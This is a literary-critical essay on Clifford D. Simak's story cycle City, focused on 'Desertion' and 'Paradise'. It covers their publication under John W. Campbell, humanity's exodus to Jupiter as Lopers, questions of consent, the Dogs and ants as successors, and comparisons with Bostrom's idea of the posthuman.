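# Clifford D. Simak's "Desertion" and "Paradise": humanity's choice to leave its human form in City

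## What happens in "Desertion", and how did it come to be published?

"Desertion" (1944) and "Paradise" (1946) are science fiction stories by the American writer Clifford D. Simak. In the first, a man and his dog take on the bodies of animals native to Jupiter and refuse to change back. In the second, most of humanity follows them. Both stories belong to *City* (1952), a book of eight connected tales that starts with people gradually leaving the cities and ends, thousands of years later, on an Earth where human beings are a legend.

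Simak (1904–1988) came from rural Wisconsin and worked as a newspaperman, in Minneapolis from 1939 to 1976. He wrote fiction on the side. *Post-dog tales about human extinction* (Sýkora, 2021) counts 27 novels and more than 120 shorter works. He won three Hugo Awards and a Nebula, and in 1977 the American science fiction writers' association made him its third Grand Master. *Astounding Science Fiction* was the magazine that mattered most to his early career, because of John W. Campbell, who became its editor in late 1937 and dominated the field for the next decade. Simak had almost given up science fiction by then. Campbell's appointment brought him back, and he later told a friend, the scholar Francis Lyall, how much he owed to it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D* dates the arrival of "the full Simak" to the story "City", which Campbell printed in May 1944.

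When the small publisher Gnome Press brought the stories out as a book, Simak added a preface and a note before each tale. These frame the stories as a cycle of legends told by Dogs, the speaking dogs who now hold Earth. The Dogs tell them round the fire, and the pups ask what Man was, or a city, or a war. The notes are presented as the work of Dog scholars, who quarrel over the texts as human scholars do over scripture. Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*, points out that these scholars do not quite believe humans existed, and that they think Dogs invented robots because robots serve them so conveniently as hands. The note on the fourth tale, "Desertion", describes it as short but probably "the most rewarding of the eight". Simak wrote a ninth story, "Epilog", for a Campbell memorial anthology in 1973. It has no Dog's note, and only some later editions include it.

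"Desertion" is set on Jupiter, but the three tales before it take place mostly on Earth. In them, people leave the cities for country estates. A surgeon, Jerome Webster, cannot leave his house even to save the life of Juwain, a Martian philosopher. A census taker meets the first speaking dog and Joe, a solitary and highly intelligent mutant.

### Five men out, none back

Kent Fowler runs Dome No. 3 of the Jovian survey. Simak's Jupiter has a solid surface, which nobody now believes in, with a pressure of fifteen thousand pounds per square inch and a constant rain of corrosive alkali. People can live there only behind metal walls that machinery holds up. In *Diserzione*, the story's Italian version, Simak (1944) explains that if the machines stopped, the energy in the walls would fail and everyone inside would be dead in moments. Humanity plans to take over Jupiter as it has already taken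 over the smaller planets, but nobody can settle a planet this way.

The survey plans to explore by converting men into Lopers, the toughest of the native animals. Its biologists have studied the Loper, and a machine called the converter uses their data to rebuild a human body as a Loper's while preserving memory and personality. The converter can also reverse the change, so a man should be able to go out, look around, come back, become human again and report. When the story opens, four men have gone out, in two pairs, and none has returned.

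Fowler is briefing the fifth, Harold Allen, while Fowler's old dog, Towser, scratches at a flea under the desk. Fowler asks whether Allen would like to do anything first, and barely stops himself from suggesting a letter. Allen looks at his watch and leaves, and like the four men before him, he does not come back. Miss Stanley, the best converter operator in the solar system, is watching Fowler, who fusses with his papers because he does not dare meet her eyes. She soon makes clear that she thinks he is sending young men to their deaths from the safety of an office so that he can go down in history as the man who opened Jupiter.

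The people in the dome consider three explanations. The converter may be faulty and produce something that is not quite a Loper, but Miss Stanley says there is nothing wrong with her machine. The biologists may have misunderstood the Loper and supplied bad data to a perfect machine, but they stand by their figures. The remaining possibility is death outside, from some danger that nobody has thought of. Fowler has no one else left to blame, and Miss Stanley's charge has stung him, so he announces that he will go next. He takes his dog, Towser, because he would feel bad about leaving him behind.

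Everything on that list is a way for conversion to fail. In fact, the men are alive and well, and have stayed out because they like it. This occurs to nobody, partly because Fowler knows the surface only through a televisor and human eyes, which show him a hell of fumes and thunderbolts that no man seems likely to prefer. More disappearances would not have helped explain the earlier ones, because neither a dead man nor a contented one reports back. Only someone who had been a Loper and returned could settle the matter, and being a Loper removes the wish to return. The survey's planners assumed that a man who had seen the surface would still want what he wanted when he left. Fowler goes out to solve the mystery and does, but he also stays, which brings the dome's losses to six men and a dog.

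### What conversion changes

The first change is in Fowler's senses. He had expected tumult, but the downpour becomes a "drifting purple mist" over red and purple turf and the lightning "flares of pure ecstasy", in a passage Fletcher Vredenburgh quotes in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*. The gale is now a breeze, and the poisonous air smells of lavender. An ammonia waterfall makes music as it drops over a cliff of frozen oxygen. Jupiter itself has not changed, but it feels mild to a body made for it.

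Towser, who was an ageing, flea-ridden dog, is now healthy and delighted with his new body, and he and Fowler race each other to the waterfall. They can also talk by telepathy, which Fowler discovers when he calls the dog and Towser answers. Fowler is astonished, and Towser replies that he always talked to Fowler, who could never understand him. The joke is also the first thing on Jupiter that makes Fowler revise his opinion of his old self. He now sees people as living in "terrible loneliness", signalling to one another with their tongues like Boy Scouts with flags.

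The story makes a much larger claim about the change in reasoning. Extracts in SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v34n03, November 1944*, a review of the whole issue, show how this change begins. Towser remarks that the music is vibrations of falling water. Fowler objects that Towser knows nothing about vibrations, and Towser agrees that the idea just popped into his head. A moment later Fowler, who has never known anything about metals or colours, thinks of the formula for a process that would make metal able to withstand Jupiter's pressure. He also sorts the colours of the waterfall into their exact order in the spectrum.

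Simak gives Fowler the formula that Dome No. 3 needs most, for a metal that would free people from depending on walls that fail when the machines stop. The formula is also the only one of Fowler's new insights that anybody in the dome could test. The rest is a "vague whispering" of mysteries beyond human thought, which a man on a strong drug might also report. Fowler does not go back with the formula, so within "Desertion" nobody finds out whether it works. The reader has only Fowler's word, and his dog's, that his mind is sharper, though Simak plainly means them to be right.

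This leads Fowler to say of the human race, "Maybe we are the morons of the universe." He gives two different explanations. At first he thinks that he and Towser are now using their brains "down to the last hidden corner", which suggests that people always had the ability but failed to use it. A little later he blames the human body, which he says is poorly equipped for thinking and may lack some of the senses that true knowledge requires. Kelly, in Black Gate, rejects the first explanation as similar to the myth that people use ten per cent of their brains, and there is no good reason to disagree. He is more sympathetic to the second, since humans do perceive only a narrow part of what there is to perceive. The plot also depends on the second explanation, because people could fix mere neglect of their brains at home with effort or training, without needing a different body. Sýkora reads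 the story this second way when he compares it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of the posthuman, a being with capacities far beyond any present person's.

### "Back into a man"

In the story's last four lines, Towser says he can't go back, and Fowler says he can't either. "They would turn me back into a dog," says Towser. "And me," says Fowler, "back into a man."

"Can't" here means that they could not bear to go back. Nothing physical prevents them, since the dome is visible in the distance and Miss Stanley's machine works. But Fowler now feels that he could not live in his old body even for a short time, knowing what it shuts out, though in "Paradise", five years later, he does.

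The last line gets its force from the order of the speakers. Towser goes first, and readers agree with him at once. He is an old dog who has gained speech, a sound body and an equal's share in his master's company, and no one would expect him to give those up. Fowler then makes the same complaint, with "man" in place of "dog", and readers who have just sided with Towser have no obvious reason to object. But while human readers can vouch for Towser's gain, because they have speech and reasoning themselves and know what a dog is missing, they can't vouch for Fowler's. He asks people to accept that they are to a Loper what a dog is to them, and they would have to become Lopers to examine any of his evidence. He is also judging early, since by his own account he and Towser are "still mostly Earth" and only beginning to learn.

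The title puts Fowler in a worse light than the ending does. Desertion is what a soldier commits when he leaves his post, and the story appeared in November 1944, during the Second World War. Cora Buhlert, in *Retro Review*, reads the quarrel between Fowler and Miss Stanley in light of the war. She remarks drily that it must be total coincidence that Simak wrote an argument over sacrificing young men for a nebulous greater good while real-life Fowlers were sending soldiers to die by the thousand. Unlike the worst of the generals, she adds, Fowler has a conscience, and he takes the next turn himself. Her reading fits Simak's later statement that he wrote the series "in a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". Vredenburgh also reports, second-hand, that an essay by the writer Robert Silverberg ties "Desertion" directly to the news of the Holocaust reaching America in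 1943.

The plot complicates the parallel, since the men Miss Stanley mourns are not dead. Adventures Fantastic's *Retro Hugos* nonetheless calls her right on a moral level, and this seems correct. Fowler had every reason to think he was sending Allen to die, and he did it anyway. He deserves no credit for the surface turning out to be a paradise, because that was luck.

### Sixteen months in Campbell's hands

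Simak sent "Desertion" to Campbell in July 1943. It was the first story he wrote in the series, but Campbell did not print it until November 1944. Campbell first ran "City" in May, "Huddling Place" in July and "Census" in September, all set earlier in the same future. David W. Wixon, Simak's friend and literary executor, takes the submission date from Simak's journals and calls the reason for the delay a mystery.

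Wixon suggests that Simak or Campbell may already have seen that "Desertion" could carry a sequel, and that Campbell held it until the stories leading up to it were in print. "Desertion" contains no hint that it belongs to a series, so it could have been published on its own without waiting. However, "Paradise" came out nineteen months after "Desertion", and to Kelly it looks as though Simak thought for a while before deciding to go on. In "Census", though, Joe sees an error in Juwain's unfinished work and will not say what it is, and "Paradise" returns to this. That suggests some sort of plan by the summer of 1944, but it is little evidence of what was planned in July 1943.

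Sýkora instead thinks that Campbell at first refused the story because people who freely give up being human did not fit his view of what science fiction was for. Campbell liked humanity to win. For the same reason, Buhlert is surprised that the story appeared in *Astounding* at all, and jokingly wonders whether Campbell's assistant, Kay Tarrant, bought it while he was busy.

The theory that Campbell objected to humans giving up their human form is attractive but has little evidence behind it. Wixon, as quoted by Sýkora, says that Campbell "held" the story, which is not the same as refusing it. Campbell did print it, and he then printed "Paradise", in which most of the human race gives up its human form, and two more stories about the world they left behind. If he had deeply objected to the idea, he could have rejected any of these. The issue that carried "Desertion" also carried Malcolm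 Jameson's "Alien Envoy", in which far more advanced aliens offer humanity a bargain and intend to carry on as they please if it declines. This counts for only a little, since being outclassed is different from choosing to stop being human, but the stories Campbell published were evidently less uniform than his reputation suggests, as Buhlert also says. Sýkora offers the idea as a hypothesis. He grants that nobody knows what Campbell disliked in the story, if anything, and names Simak's journals and both men's letters as the places to look. Until someone does, Wixon's explanation is the better guess.

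The case for Campbell's distaste is stronger for the last of the eight tales, in which ants take over the planet, because he did refuse that one. The other seven first appeared in *Astounding*, though writers on *City* often say that all eight did. The eighth came out in a lesser magazine, *Fantastic Adventures*, in January 1951 as "The Trouble with Ants", and Simak renamed it "The Simple Way" for the book. Robert J. Ewald, in a passage that Simak Bibliography's *City* reproduces, states that Campbell did not like the idea of ants inheriting the Earth. Simak, however, said Campbell had written that they had enough of the series, and that he took Campbell at his word because he never argued with an editor. Silverberg, who records this, adds that less kind-hearted writers suspected the story was too bleak for Campbell.

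A second common error is to credit the book *City* with a Hugo. Sýkora says it won one of the Retro Hugos given out by the World Science Fiction Convention in 2020, which present-day voters award for a year when no vote was held. Those awards were for work published in 1944, so a book from 1952 was not eligible. The novelette "City" won in its category, according to Locus' *1945 Retro Hugo Awards Winners* (2020) and The Hugo Awards' *1945 Retro-Hugo Awards*. "Desertion" and "Huddling Place" were finalists for best short story but lost to Ray Bradbury's "I, Rocket". A 1973 paperback of *City* had already advertised the book as a Hugo winner. The book did win the International Fantasy Award for 1953, ahead of Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*. According to the entry *City* in an online history of Gnome Press, its first publisher, the copyright page of the first edition lists seven magazine stories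 as the book's sources but omits "Desertion".

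## How does most of humanity come to leave in "Paradise", and is the choice free?

"Paradise", published in *Astounding* in June 1946, opens with Fowler, still a Loper, outside the dome he left five years earlier. He has known all along that he should go in and report, but he has put it off because the thought of being a man again revolts him. Towser won't come because he might die in his former body before he could become a Loper again. So Fowler goes in alone, becomes a man, and travels to Earth to tell people what Jupiter is like.

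Fowler is the first Loper to go back through the converter, and he returns with his memory and personality intact, so conversion is reversible. His return also counts against the idea that converts stop caring about people, because he gives up the best life he has known, at least for a while, to tell others about it. But of the six men and a dog who went out, only he comes back, and he means to leave again. Even though conversion is reversible, anyone who planned to try Jupiter for a week and then decide would probably stay there.

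On Earth, Fowler takes his news to Tyler Webster, chairman of the World Committee and a descendant of the surgeon who let Juwain die. Webster wants him to keep quiet. He is willing to concede that a Loper's life may be better than a human one, but not that this would justify "wiping out the human race". "The human race is going places," he tells Fowler, and he talks about a racial heritage and destiny that people can't throw away. He has some grounds for optimism. As Fletcher Vredenburgh points out in Black Gate, people have colonies on Venus and plans for Pluto and Alpha Centauri, and they have been at peace for a long time.

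Webster's argument is weaker than it sounds. He weighs what humanity has done and will do against what Lopers only might do, but he doesn't know either future. What humanity has already done will still have happened if everybody leaves, though there may be no one left who cares about it. His argument works only if the human race has a claim on its members that outweighs their own good. Fowler, by contrast, came back for the sake of individual people, and he wants each of them to have the chance he had.

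### The Juwain philosophy

Webster opposes Fowler, but Fowler's more basic problem is that he can't describe what he has found. Human language developed around human senses and has no words for most of what a Loper perceives. Sýkora describes the experience as subjective and non-transferable, so Fowler has no way to convince anybody.

Other kinds of proof would not help much. If Fowler gave engineers a working formula for a pressure-proof metal, they would learn that Lopers think well, but not whether it is good to be one. More witnesses would make it less likely that Fowler is lying or peculiar, but they too would lack the words to describe the experience. On his own, Fowler might have persuaded a few adventurous people and been a curiosity to everyone else.

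The mutant Joe removes this obstacle with the Juwain philosophy. Reactor's *Gone to the Dogs* recounts that Juwain had nearly completed his work when Jerome Webster failed to go to him. People believed that the philosophy could advance humanity a hundred thousand years in two generations. Joe stole the unfinished text in "Census". He and the other mutants have since completed it, and in "Paradise" he explains to Tyler Webster what it does.

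A person who has the philosophy can sense another's viewpoint from inside. He knows what the other man is talking about and how he feels about it, so he understands the thought behind the words, though he need not agree with it. Sýkora distinguishes this from telepathy, which the mutants already have. Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate, adds that their telepathy is why they have no use for the philosophy. Kelly also notes that Simak links the philosophy to semantics, but leaves open whether this alludes to General Semantics, a movement of the time that blamed much human trouble on the careless use of words. It probably does, since Campbell had serialised A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*, a novel built on General Semantics, the year before.

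The mutants hide the philosophy in kaleidoscopes, which pass for toys, and in the flashing patterns of advertising signs, without asking anyone whether they want it. Looking at the patterns changes how people's minds work. After that, Fowler's halting account is enough, because listeners can grasp what he remembers even when his words don't convey it.

The Juwain philosophy also makes life on Earth better. In "Desertion", one of Fowler's main complaints about being human was that people are shut off from one another's minds. The philosophy largely overcomes that isolation, and it works in a human body. It therefore weakens one of the reasons for leaving just as it enables people to understand the case for leaving, but they still go.

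### Webster and the gun

Webster has failed to persuade Fowler to stay silent, so he can keep the news from the public, kill Fowler, or let him speak. Coats (2019) writes in *City by Clifford D. Simak* that Webster tries to suppress the report and fails. Vredenburgh writes that killing Fowler is the only way Webster can think of to stop him, and near the end of the story Webster waits for his visitor with a gun within reach.

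In "Paradise", nobody has killed another person for 125 years. Simak adds that killing has played no part in deciding human affairs for more than a thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book. Coats dates "Huddling Place" to 2117, "Census" to more than sixty years later, and the Jupiter stories to more than a century after that. A thousand years before the late twenty-third century was roughly 1300, long before the wars that drove Simak to write the series. The figure of 125 years fits Coats's dates and is more reliable.

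Sýkora reads the scene as a clash between deontology, which judges an act by whether it follows a rule, and utilitarianism, which judges it by how much good it does overall. He argues that deontology always wins in Simak's work, so even preventing humanity's extinction doesn't justify killing one man. He sees Tyler as repeating Jerome Webster's failure, since in both cases the fate of humanity depends on a single Webster who can't do what would save it.

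The outcome fits this reading, but Webster's reasoning mostly does not, because he is thinking about consequences, and a utilitarian could make the same argument. He fears that one shot could undo the long peace, because people would say that if Webster killed, they may too, and that the mutants ought to be next.

A utilitarian would also have little reason to want Fowler dead. If Fowler is right, his message will make billions of people happier and kill no one. Someone who values the human race apart from the good of the people in it would have a motive for murder, and Webster comes closest to that view. The killing might not have worked either, because the staff of the dome would know that a man had come back from the surface, and other Lopers could follow him.

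Webster puts the gun away because he thinks he can still talk to Fowler, not because he has accepted the end of humanity. Fowler has almost certainly seen the flashing sign in the street, and if he hasn't, Webster still has a kaleidoscope. The Juwain philosophy works in both directions, so Fowler should now be able to feel what Webster feels about the human race. Webster goes to the door with that hope, and the story ends there. He chooses persuasion over murder, and the later stories show that persuasion failed. The end of *City* better supports Sýkora's general claim, because there the Dogs refuse to kill the ants even though they know it is the only way to keep the planet.

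### Is it extinction?

Webster thinks of the exodus as "the end of the race itself", and many critics agree with him. Sýkora calls it a voluntary extinction and a "hedonistic suicide". Gerry Canavan's *After Humanity* (2016), which compares *City* with Kurt Vonnegut's *Galápagos*, also reads *City* as a novel of extinction and successor species, though it finds humanism beneath the book's pessimism. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction instead describes the exodus as an escape from the limits of the human body to transcendence on Jupiter.

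Extinction normally means that the members of a species die and leave no descendants. In "Paradise" nobody has to die. The people who go to Jupiter keep their memories and personalities, and Fowler has shown that they can become human again. Leaving is therefore not suicide, unless conversion destroys the person and replaces him with a copy, which Simak never suggests. The species also survives in this story, because some people stay.

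Webster has reason to worry. A species needs new members, and any children the converts have will presumably be Lopers with no memory of being human. Human institutions on Earth would also fail for lack of people to run them, long before the last human died. But "exodus" is the better name for what happens in "Paradise", because the end of human life on Earth would be a later result that nobody who left needed to intend.

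### How free is the choice?

Simak never shows anyone deciding to go. Vredenburgh notes that readers do not see the public's immediate reaction to Fowler's message. "Paradise" ends before the news has had its full effect, and in the next story, "Hobbies", most people are long gone. No scene shows a family arguing about it or a frightened person giving in to friends, so readers have to judge whether the exodus was voluntary by the conditions in which people chose.

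Those conditions are good in several ways. No one forces people to leave, and the most powerful official in the story wants them to stay. People can refuse, since several thousand are still living in Geneva centuries later. They also know far more about what they are choosing than most emigrants or most couples who decide to have a child, because the Juwain philosophy lets them feel what it was like for Fowler. If consent is informed when people understand the offer, theirs is better informed than any consent in real life.

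But they did not consent to the philosophy itself. Someone who picks up a kaleidoscope has agreed only to look at coloured patterns, and the mutants use this to make a lasting change in how he thinks. That wrongs him even if the change is an improvement and he is later glad of it. Webster is no better here, since he counts on the same devices to soften Fowler.

It is harder to tell whether the change also distorts the decision about Jupiter, because Joe describes the change in two ways. He first says that the philosophy makes people recognise a viewpoint without necessarily agreeing with it, which would leave them free to understand Fowler completely and stay at home. But he then tells Webster that "you have to accept the validity of another man's ideas and knowledge". If people have to accept what Fowler knows, and Fowler knows that Jupiter is paradise, they can no longer doubt him, as they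 would need to do to judge his offer. On that reading, the exodus would be close to mass hypnosis. The first reading is more likely, partly because Webster gets the philosophy too and still doesn't want people to go.

Even on the first reading, people receive one man's experience, which is a biased sample. Fowler is human again when he speaks, so they get a human's memory of being a Loper and his longing to go back. They do not hear from anyone who tried Jupiter and disliked it, and no such person appears in either story. They could in principle grasp Webster's attachment to humanity just as fully. If they did and still left, that would be strong evidence that they chose freely, but Simak does not tell us whether Webster ever put his case to them.

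Joe also decides the timing. By Coats's dates, he has had Juwain's text for over a century. If he had released the completed work a few generations earlier, people would already have been used to understanding one another when they heard Fowler's news, and perhaps would have had a life on Earth they were less willing to leave. Instead the philosophy and the offer of Jupiter arrive together, and humanity never finds out what it could have done with the philosophy alone.

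Joe's timing has three plausible explanations. Sýkora thinks he acts out of a childish love of amusement and has no interest in improving humanity. Vredenburgh says much the same about the ants, which Joe raised to civilisation "for the heck of it". His amusement may also be darker mischief, if he sees what the philosophy will do to Webster's hopes and enjoys it. Or he may want human beings off the planet, which would explain why he held the philosophy back until it could empty the Earth.

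Play with some malice in it best explains what Joe does. In "Census" he tells the census taker that "race preservation is a myth", and that when a man dies the race ends for him. Someone who believes this has no reason to save humanity, but he also has no obvious reason to remove it for the benefit of his own kind. The mutants live apart even from one another and later leave for other worlds, so they do not seem to have wanted Earth very much. The timing is the best evidence for a plan to clear people away, but a practical joker would have picked the same moment. Joe's motive matters less to the question of consent than it might seem. If Fowler's account is true, people understand it just as well even if Joe, who helped them understand it, is laughing at them.

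Even without Joe, each departure would put pressure on the people who remain, because it makes Earth a little emptier. The first emigrants leave a busy, peaceful civilisation, but by the time the last ones choose, the streets are deserted and their friends have gone. Simak had described the same process on a smaller scale in "City", where families moved to the country for good reasons and left the remaining townspeople among abandoned houses. Some of the later emigrants to Jupiter may have gone only because the earlier ones did. Children would have had even less say, since parents who left would almost certainly have taken them along.

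Conversion also becomes harder to undo as more people leave. A returning Loper needs a dome that is still standing and somebody, human or robot, to operate the converter. Fowler had both when he returned, but they might be gone by the time another Loper changed his mind a century later.

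## Who inherits Earth, and did humanity hand it over?

"Hobbies", from November 1946, takes place about a thousand years after the exodus. Five thousand people remain in Geneva, the last human city, and they have nothing they need to do. They paint, invent elaborate cocktails or write books that nobody is waiting to read. In the story, Ewald lists what disappeared with the others: government, law, commerce, religion and the family. He blames the aimlessness on the Juwain philosophy, from which people had hoped for so much. But five thousand rich people on an empty planet would probably drift even without that philosophy.

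Many of them have given up on waking life. Some spend their time in artificial worlds, and others take the Sleep, a suspended animation with dreams. Jon Webster's former wife, Sara, takes it hoping to wake in a better age. Webster's son Tom has gone to live in the woods. Webster is writing a history of Geneva and despairs of his species.

Webster visits the old family house, where Jenkins, the robot who has served the Websters for many generations, looks after the Dogs. The Dogs are trying to build a world in which no animal kills another. They have developed psychic powers, and they listen for "cobblies", creatures from parallel worlds that no human ever noticed. One Dog, Ebenezer, cures Webster's warts. Jenkins says the Dogs and robots need people to lead them again, but Webster thinks human leadership would ruin what they have started, which he says must not be tainted by "the stale breath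 of man's thinking". He goes back to Geneva, sets off an old defensive device that seals the city, and enters the Sleep for good.

Webster's act comes closer than anything else in *City* to humanity handing over the Earth, because he knows the Dogs, wants them to have the Earth to themselves, and acts to bring that about. The people who went to Jupiter left because it was better there. Speaking dogs already existed by then, but the emigrants would have gone without them, so their leaving was not a gift of the Earth to the Dogs.

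Jon Webster seals Geneva without asking anyone else. Most of the five thousand people inside might never have gone out, which limits the harm, but those still awake lose the chance to change their minds. Sara, who hoped for a better future, will wake in a sealed city if she wakes at all. Jenkins, the Dogs' guardian, did not ask for this either, since he wanted more human involvement. Most of humanity had already left without considering the Dogs, and Webster shut in nearly everyone who remained, so it is misleading to say that humanity left Earth to the Dogs.

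### Jenkins removes the last humans

Webster's device could not shut in people who were already outside, including his son. In "Aesop", set several thousand years later, a small number of humans live among the Dogs, who have forgotten the word "man" and call humans websters. The Dogs' law, the Canons, forbids taking any life, and animals that once hunted now eat at feeding stations.

A young webster reinvents the bow and arrow and accidentally kills a bird with it. He later uses the bow to drive off a cobbly that has killed a wolf. Jenkins, now about seven thousand years old, concludes that human beings will never unlearn violence and that the Dogs' civilisation will not be safe while any of them remain. He learns from the cobbly's mind how to move between worlds, and he takes the websters to another one.

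The evidence against the websters is thin. They have caused one accident and defended one neighbour, and banishing a whole people for that would be disgraceful. Jenkins can reply that he has known humans longer than anyone, and that better weapons tend to follow the first one. His fear is reasonable, but banishment still punishes the websters for things they have not done. According to Reactor, he also sends them to the cobblies' world to end the threat from the cobblies. If so, he condemns the websters for their violence and then uses it to protect the Dogs.

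The removal gives the Dogs the planet, but Jenkins, a servant they inherited from the Websters, makes that decision, not the humans. He is finishing what Jon Webster began, to the detriment of Webster's own kind.

Ewald concludes that humanity in *City* "is merely shuffled off to a new world", where human ambition and cussedness could perhaps begin again. Sýkora finds a similar consolation in "Aesop", since a human race with endless worlds could repeat its history for ever. The next story makes this hard to believe. It takes place about five thousand years after "Aesop", and by then the exiles have been gone for four thousand, so they lasted roughly a thousand years. Ewald writes only that they "disappeared", which could mean that they moved again, but according to Reactor they died out.

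### How the Dogs lose the planet

The ants of "The Simple Way" (1951) owe their civilisation to Joe. Ordinary ants in Wisconsin have to start again every spring, so he put a dome over an anthill to let them work through the winter. When they had made some progress, he broke the dome and scattered them with his foot. They carried on without him, and their building now covers the area of a township and is still growing. They get labour by planting tiny flea-like machines on the other animals. The machines call away the robots that the Dogs and other animals depend on for hands.

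Ewald describes what happens next in *The Simple Way*. Homer, the leader of the Dogs, asks Jenkins for help. Jenkins goes to Geneva and wakes Jon Webster, who treats the ants as a household pest and tells him they are no trouble because you can poison them. Webster had sealed himself away to keep the Dogs free of human thinking, but his advice is an example of it. Jenkins thanks him, lets him go back to sleep, and decides that the Dogs will have to lose a world.

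Jenkins makes this decision for the Dogs, though critics usually credit them with it. Sýkora writes that the Dogs leave because they do not want to break their highest moral rule, and Ewald praises them for having learned to solve such problems by moving away. But Jenkins tells them that the websters had no answer, so they never get the chance to refuse the poison. He is probably right that they would have refused it. They have no chemistry, and for five thousand years they have killed nothing, not even a flea. But if he had been certain of that, he would have had little reason to hide the answer. Tyler Webster tried to do much the same with the news of Jupiter, though readers tend to find his attempt sinister and Jenkins's touching.

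The ants inherit Earth because they take it and nobody is willing to stop them. Humanity contributed only through Joe, who had no plan for the ants.

In "Epilog", the ants' succession ends too. Jenkins is alone with the mice at the Webster house, surrounded by the ants' city. He realises that the city has gone dead, breaks through its wall, and finds endless copies of one sculpture, a human boot kicking over an anthill. In Black Gate, Mark R. Kelly calls it a key idea of the later stories that the ants succeed because they are stable in their environment, while human beings are not. "Epilog" undermines that contrast, because the ants die out too.

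The ants remembered humanity accurately, though they had met only one man, who kicked their home to pieces. The Dogs have a whole cycle of legends about people but hardly believe people existed. Their scholars doubt that the eighth tale is genuine, partly because Dogs and ants share a world in it, which suggests that there are no ants where the scholars live. The scholars may well descend from the Dogs who moved to another world, and no longer know that they don't live on the original Earth.

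The Dogs could have learned this history from robots. In "The Simple Way", a ten-thousand-year-old wild robot called Andrew tells Homer the history of men and dogs from memory. The wild robots, who serve nobody, also have the best claim to one part of the human inheritance, the stars that Tyler Webster hoped people would reach. The Dogs think that stars are lights hanging in the sky. In "Epilog", Andrew lands in a spaceship, tells Jenkins that other worlds have life, and invites him along because "there is work to do".

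### Why Simak wrote humanity out

Simak gave his reasons more than once. He begins his foreword to *Градът*, the Bulgarian edition of *City*, by saying that the book came out of disillusion. The world was going through a war that killed millions and produced a weapon able to destroy whole peoples. Kelly finds the same thought in Simak's 1976 introduction, where Simak writes of the "horror that men would inflict on one another". Sharp (2023), in *A Pastoral Philosophy of Clifford D. Simak*, reports that Simak told an interviewer he could not bear a future dominated by humans. Sharp does not name the interview, but the remark is consistent with Simak's other statements.

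Simak gave these recollections three decades later, and they explain some of the stories better than others. The first four came out before the bombing of Hiroshima. He was already thinking about atomic war, since in "City" people leave the cities and so make war less likely by removing its targets. But he clears the planet of human beings only in the stories published after the bombing.

Simak's motive also fits the exodus badly. If he wanted to write humanity out because it kills, it is odd that the people who leave for Jupiter gave up killing one another long ago and go because they have heard of something better. His anger at war shows much more clearly in "Aesop" and "The Simple Way", where a webster who picks up a stick or wakes from a long sleep soon proposes to kill something. Simak seems to have emptied the Earth for two different reasons, that human life is too small in the Jupiter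 stories and that human beings are too dangerous in the later ones. Only the danger is a reason for wanting somebody else to have the planet.

### Are the Dogs worthy heirs?

Gerry Canavan's *After Humanity* examines whether humanistic values can survive the thought that human extinction is inevitable. He finds "submerged humanisms" in *City* and *Galápagos*, but not in the third book he discusses, H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Simak's portrayal of the Dogs amply supports him. They have no human ancestry, but they are merciful and loyal, they tell stories round the fire, and their scholars squabble over texts. Human readers like them because they have many of the qualities that humans like in one another. Vonnegut does nearly the reverse in *Galápagos*, where our own descendants become small-brained animals something like sea lions and lose most of what people value.

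The French scholar Juliette Feyel, whose 2016 article Sýkora cites, compares *City* with Michel Houellebecq's novel *The Possibility of an Island* (2005). Houellebecq admired and borrowed Simak's method of telling the human story from a future that looks back on it. In his novel the successors are clones, who read and comment on the life story of the man they were copied from, much as the Dog scholars comment on their legends. Unlike the Dogs, the clones have a full record and know exactly whom they have replaced. Feyel also argues that Simak blurs the line between human and dog. That seems right, and it makes "successor" a less clear-cut word, because a human surgeon gave the Dogs speech and machines made by humans serve as their hands.

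Sýkora sees the Dogs as carrying on ideals that humans held but never reached. This is true of the rule against killing, which the people of "Paradise" kept among themselves and the Dogs extend to every animal. It is less true of the rest of the Dogs' culture. Jon Webster gave up the Earth because he thought the Dogs were exploring something people had passed by, and if he was right, they are not finishing a human project.

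The Dogs keep their rule against killing for longer than any human society has kept one like it. But because nothing eats anything else, the animals multiply until the Dogs have to hold a lottery to send some of them to other worlds. The Dogs then lose the planet, and Ewald points out that in moving away they also give up property rights, which humans have fought over more than almost anything else.

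But Simak makes pacifism much easier for the Dogs by giving them other worlds to move to. They lose their home by sparing the ants, but none of their lives. If there were only one Earth, the ants' building would eventually leave no room for any other animal, and a law against killing would give the Dogs no guidance on what to do about that. Simak never puts them in this position. Their choice is still admirable, and most human governments would have used the poison even if they could have left.

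The Dogs also stay innocent partly because Jenkins makes the ugly decisions. He banishes the websters, and he doesn't tell the Dogs that the ants could be poisoned. When the Dogs go, he leaves the sleepers of Geneva behind on a planet that is turning into an anthill, including the man who gave the Dogs their chance. The Dogs are kinder than the humans they replace, but a robot built to look after people has looked after them for thousands of years, and Simak does not show whether they could have stayed so kind without him.

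## Is becoming a Loper like becoming posthuman or being uploaded?

In his first hour on Jupiter's surface, Fowler senses mysteries beyond human thought and a beauty that no dreamer on Earth has imagined. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, asks readers to imagine that they have just turned 170, that every day is a joy, and that they listen to "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Sýkora quotes the two passages one after the other, and they are strikingly alike for texts written more than sixty years apart.

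Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He counts three capacities. Healthspan is the ability to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning, attention and special faculties such as an ear for music. Emotion is the ability to enjoy life and respond appropriately to events and other people.

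One such capacity is enough, so Lopers qualify on cognition alone if Fowler is right about his own mind. Their healthspan is less certain, because Towser's worn-out body becomes only as sound as a healthy young dog's, and Fowler's five years on Jupiter are too few to show that Lopers outlive people. The result for emotion is mixed. Fowler enjoys life more than any human could, but he treats other people worse than before, at least at first. Buhlert notes that he pities the people in the dome for not knowing what they are missing. Yet for five years he lets them think he is dead, when he could have walked in and told them otherwise.

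Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He relies mainly on the judgement of people who already have a lot of some capacity, such as health or musical ability. Healthy people of ninety usually want another year. Gifted musicians seem keener to improve than people with no ear for music, though he admits this is only his impression. He thinks it would be odd if having more of these capacities stopped being worthwhile exactly where the human range ends.

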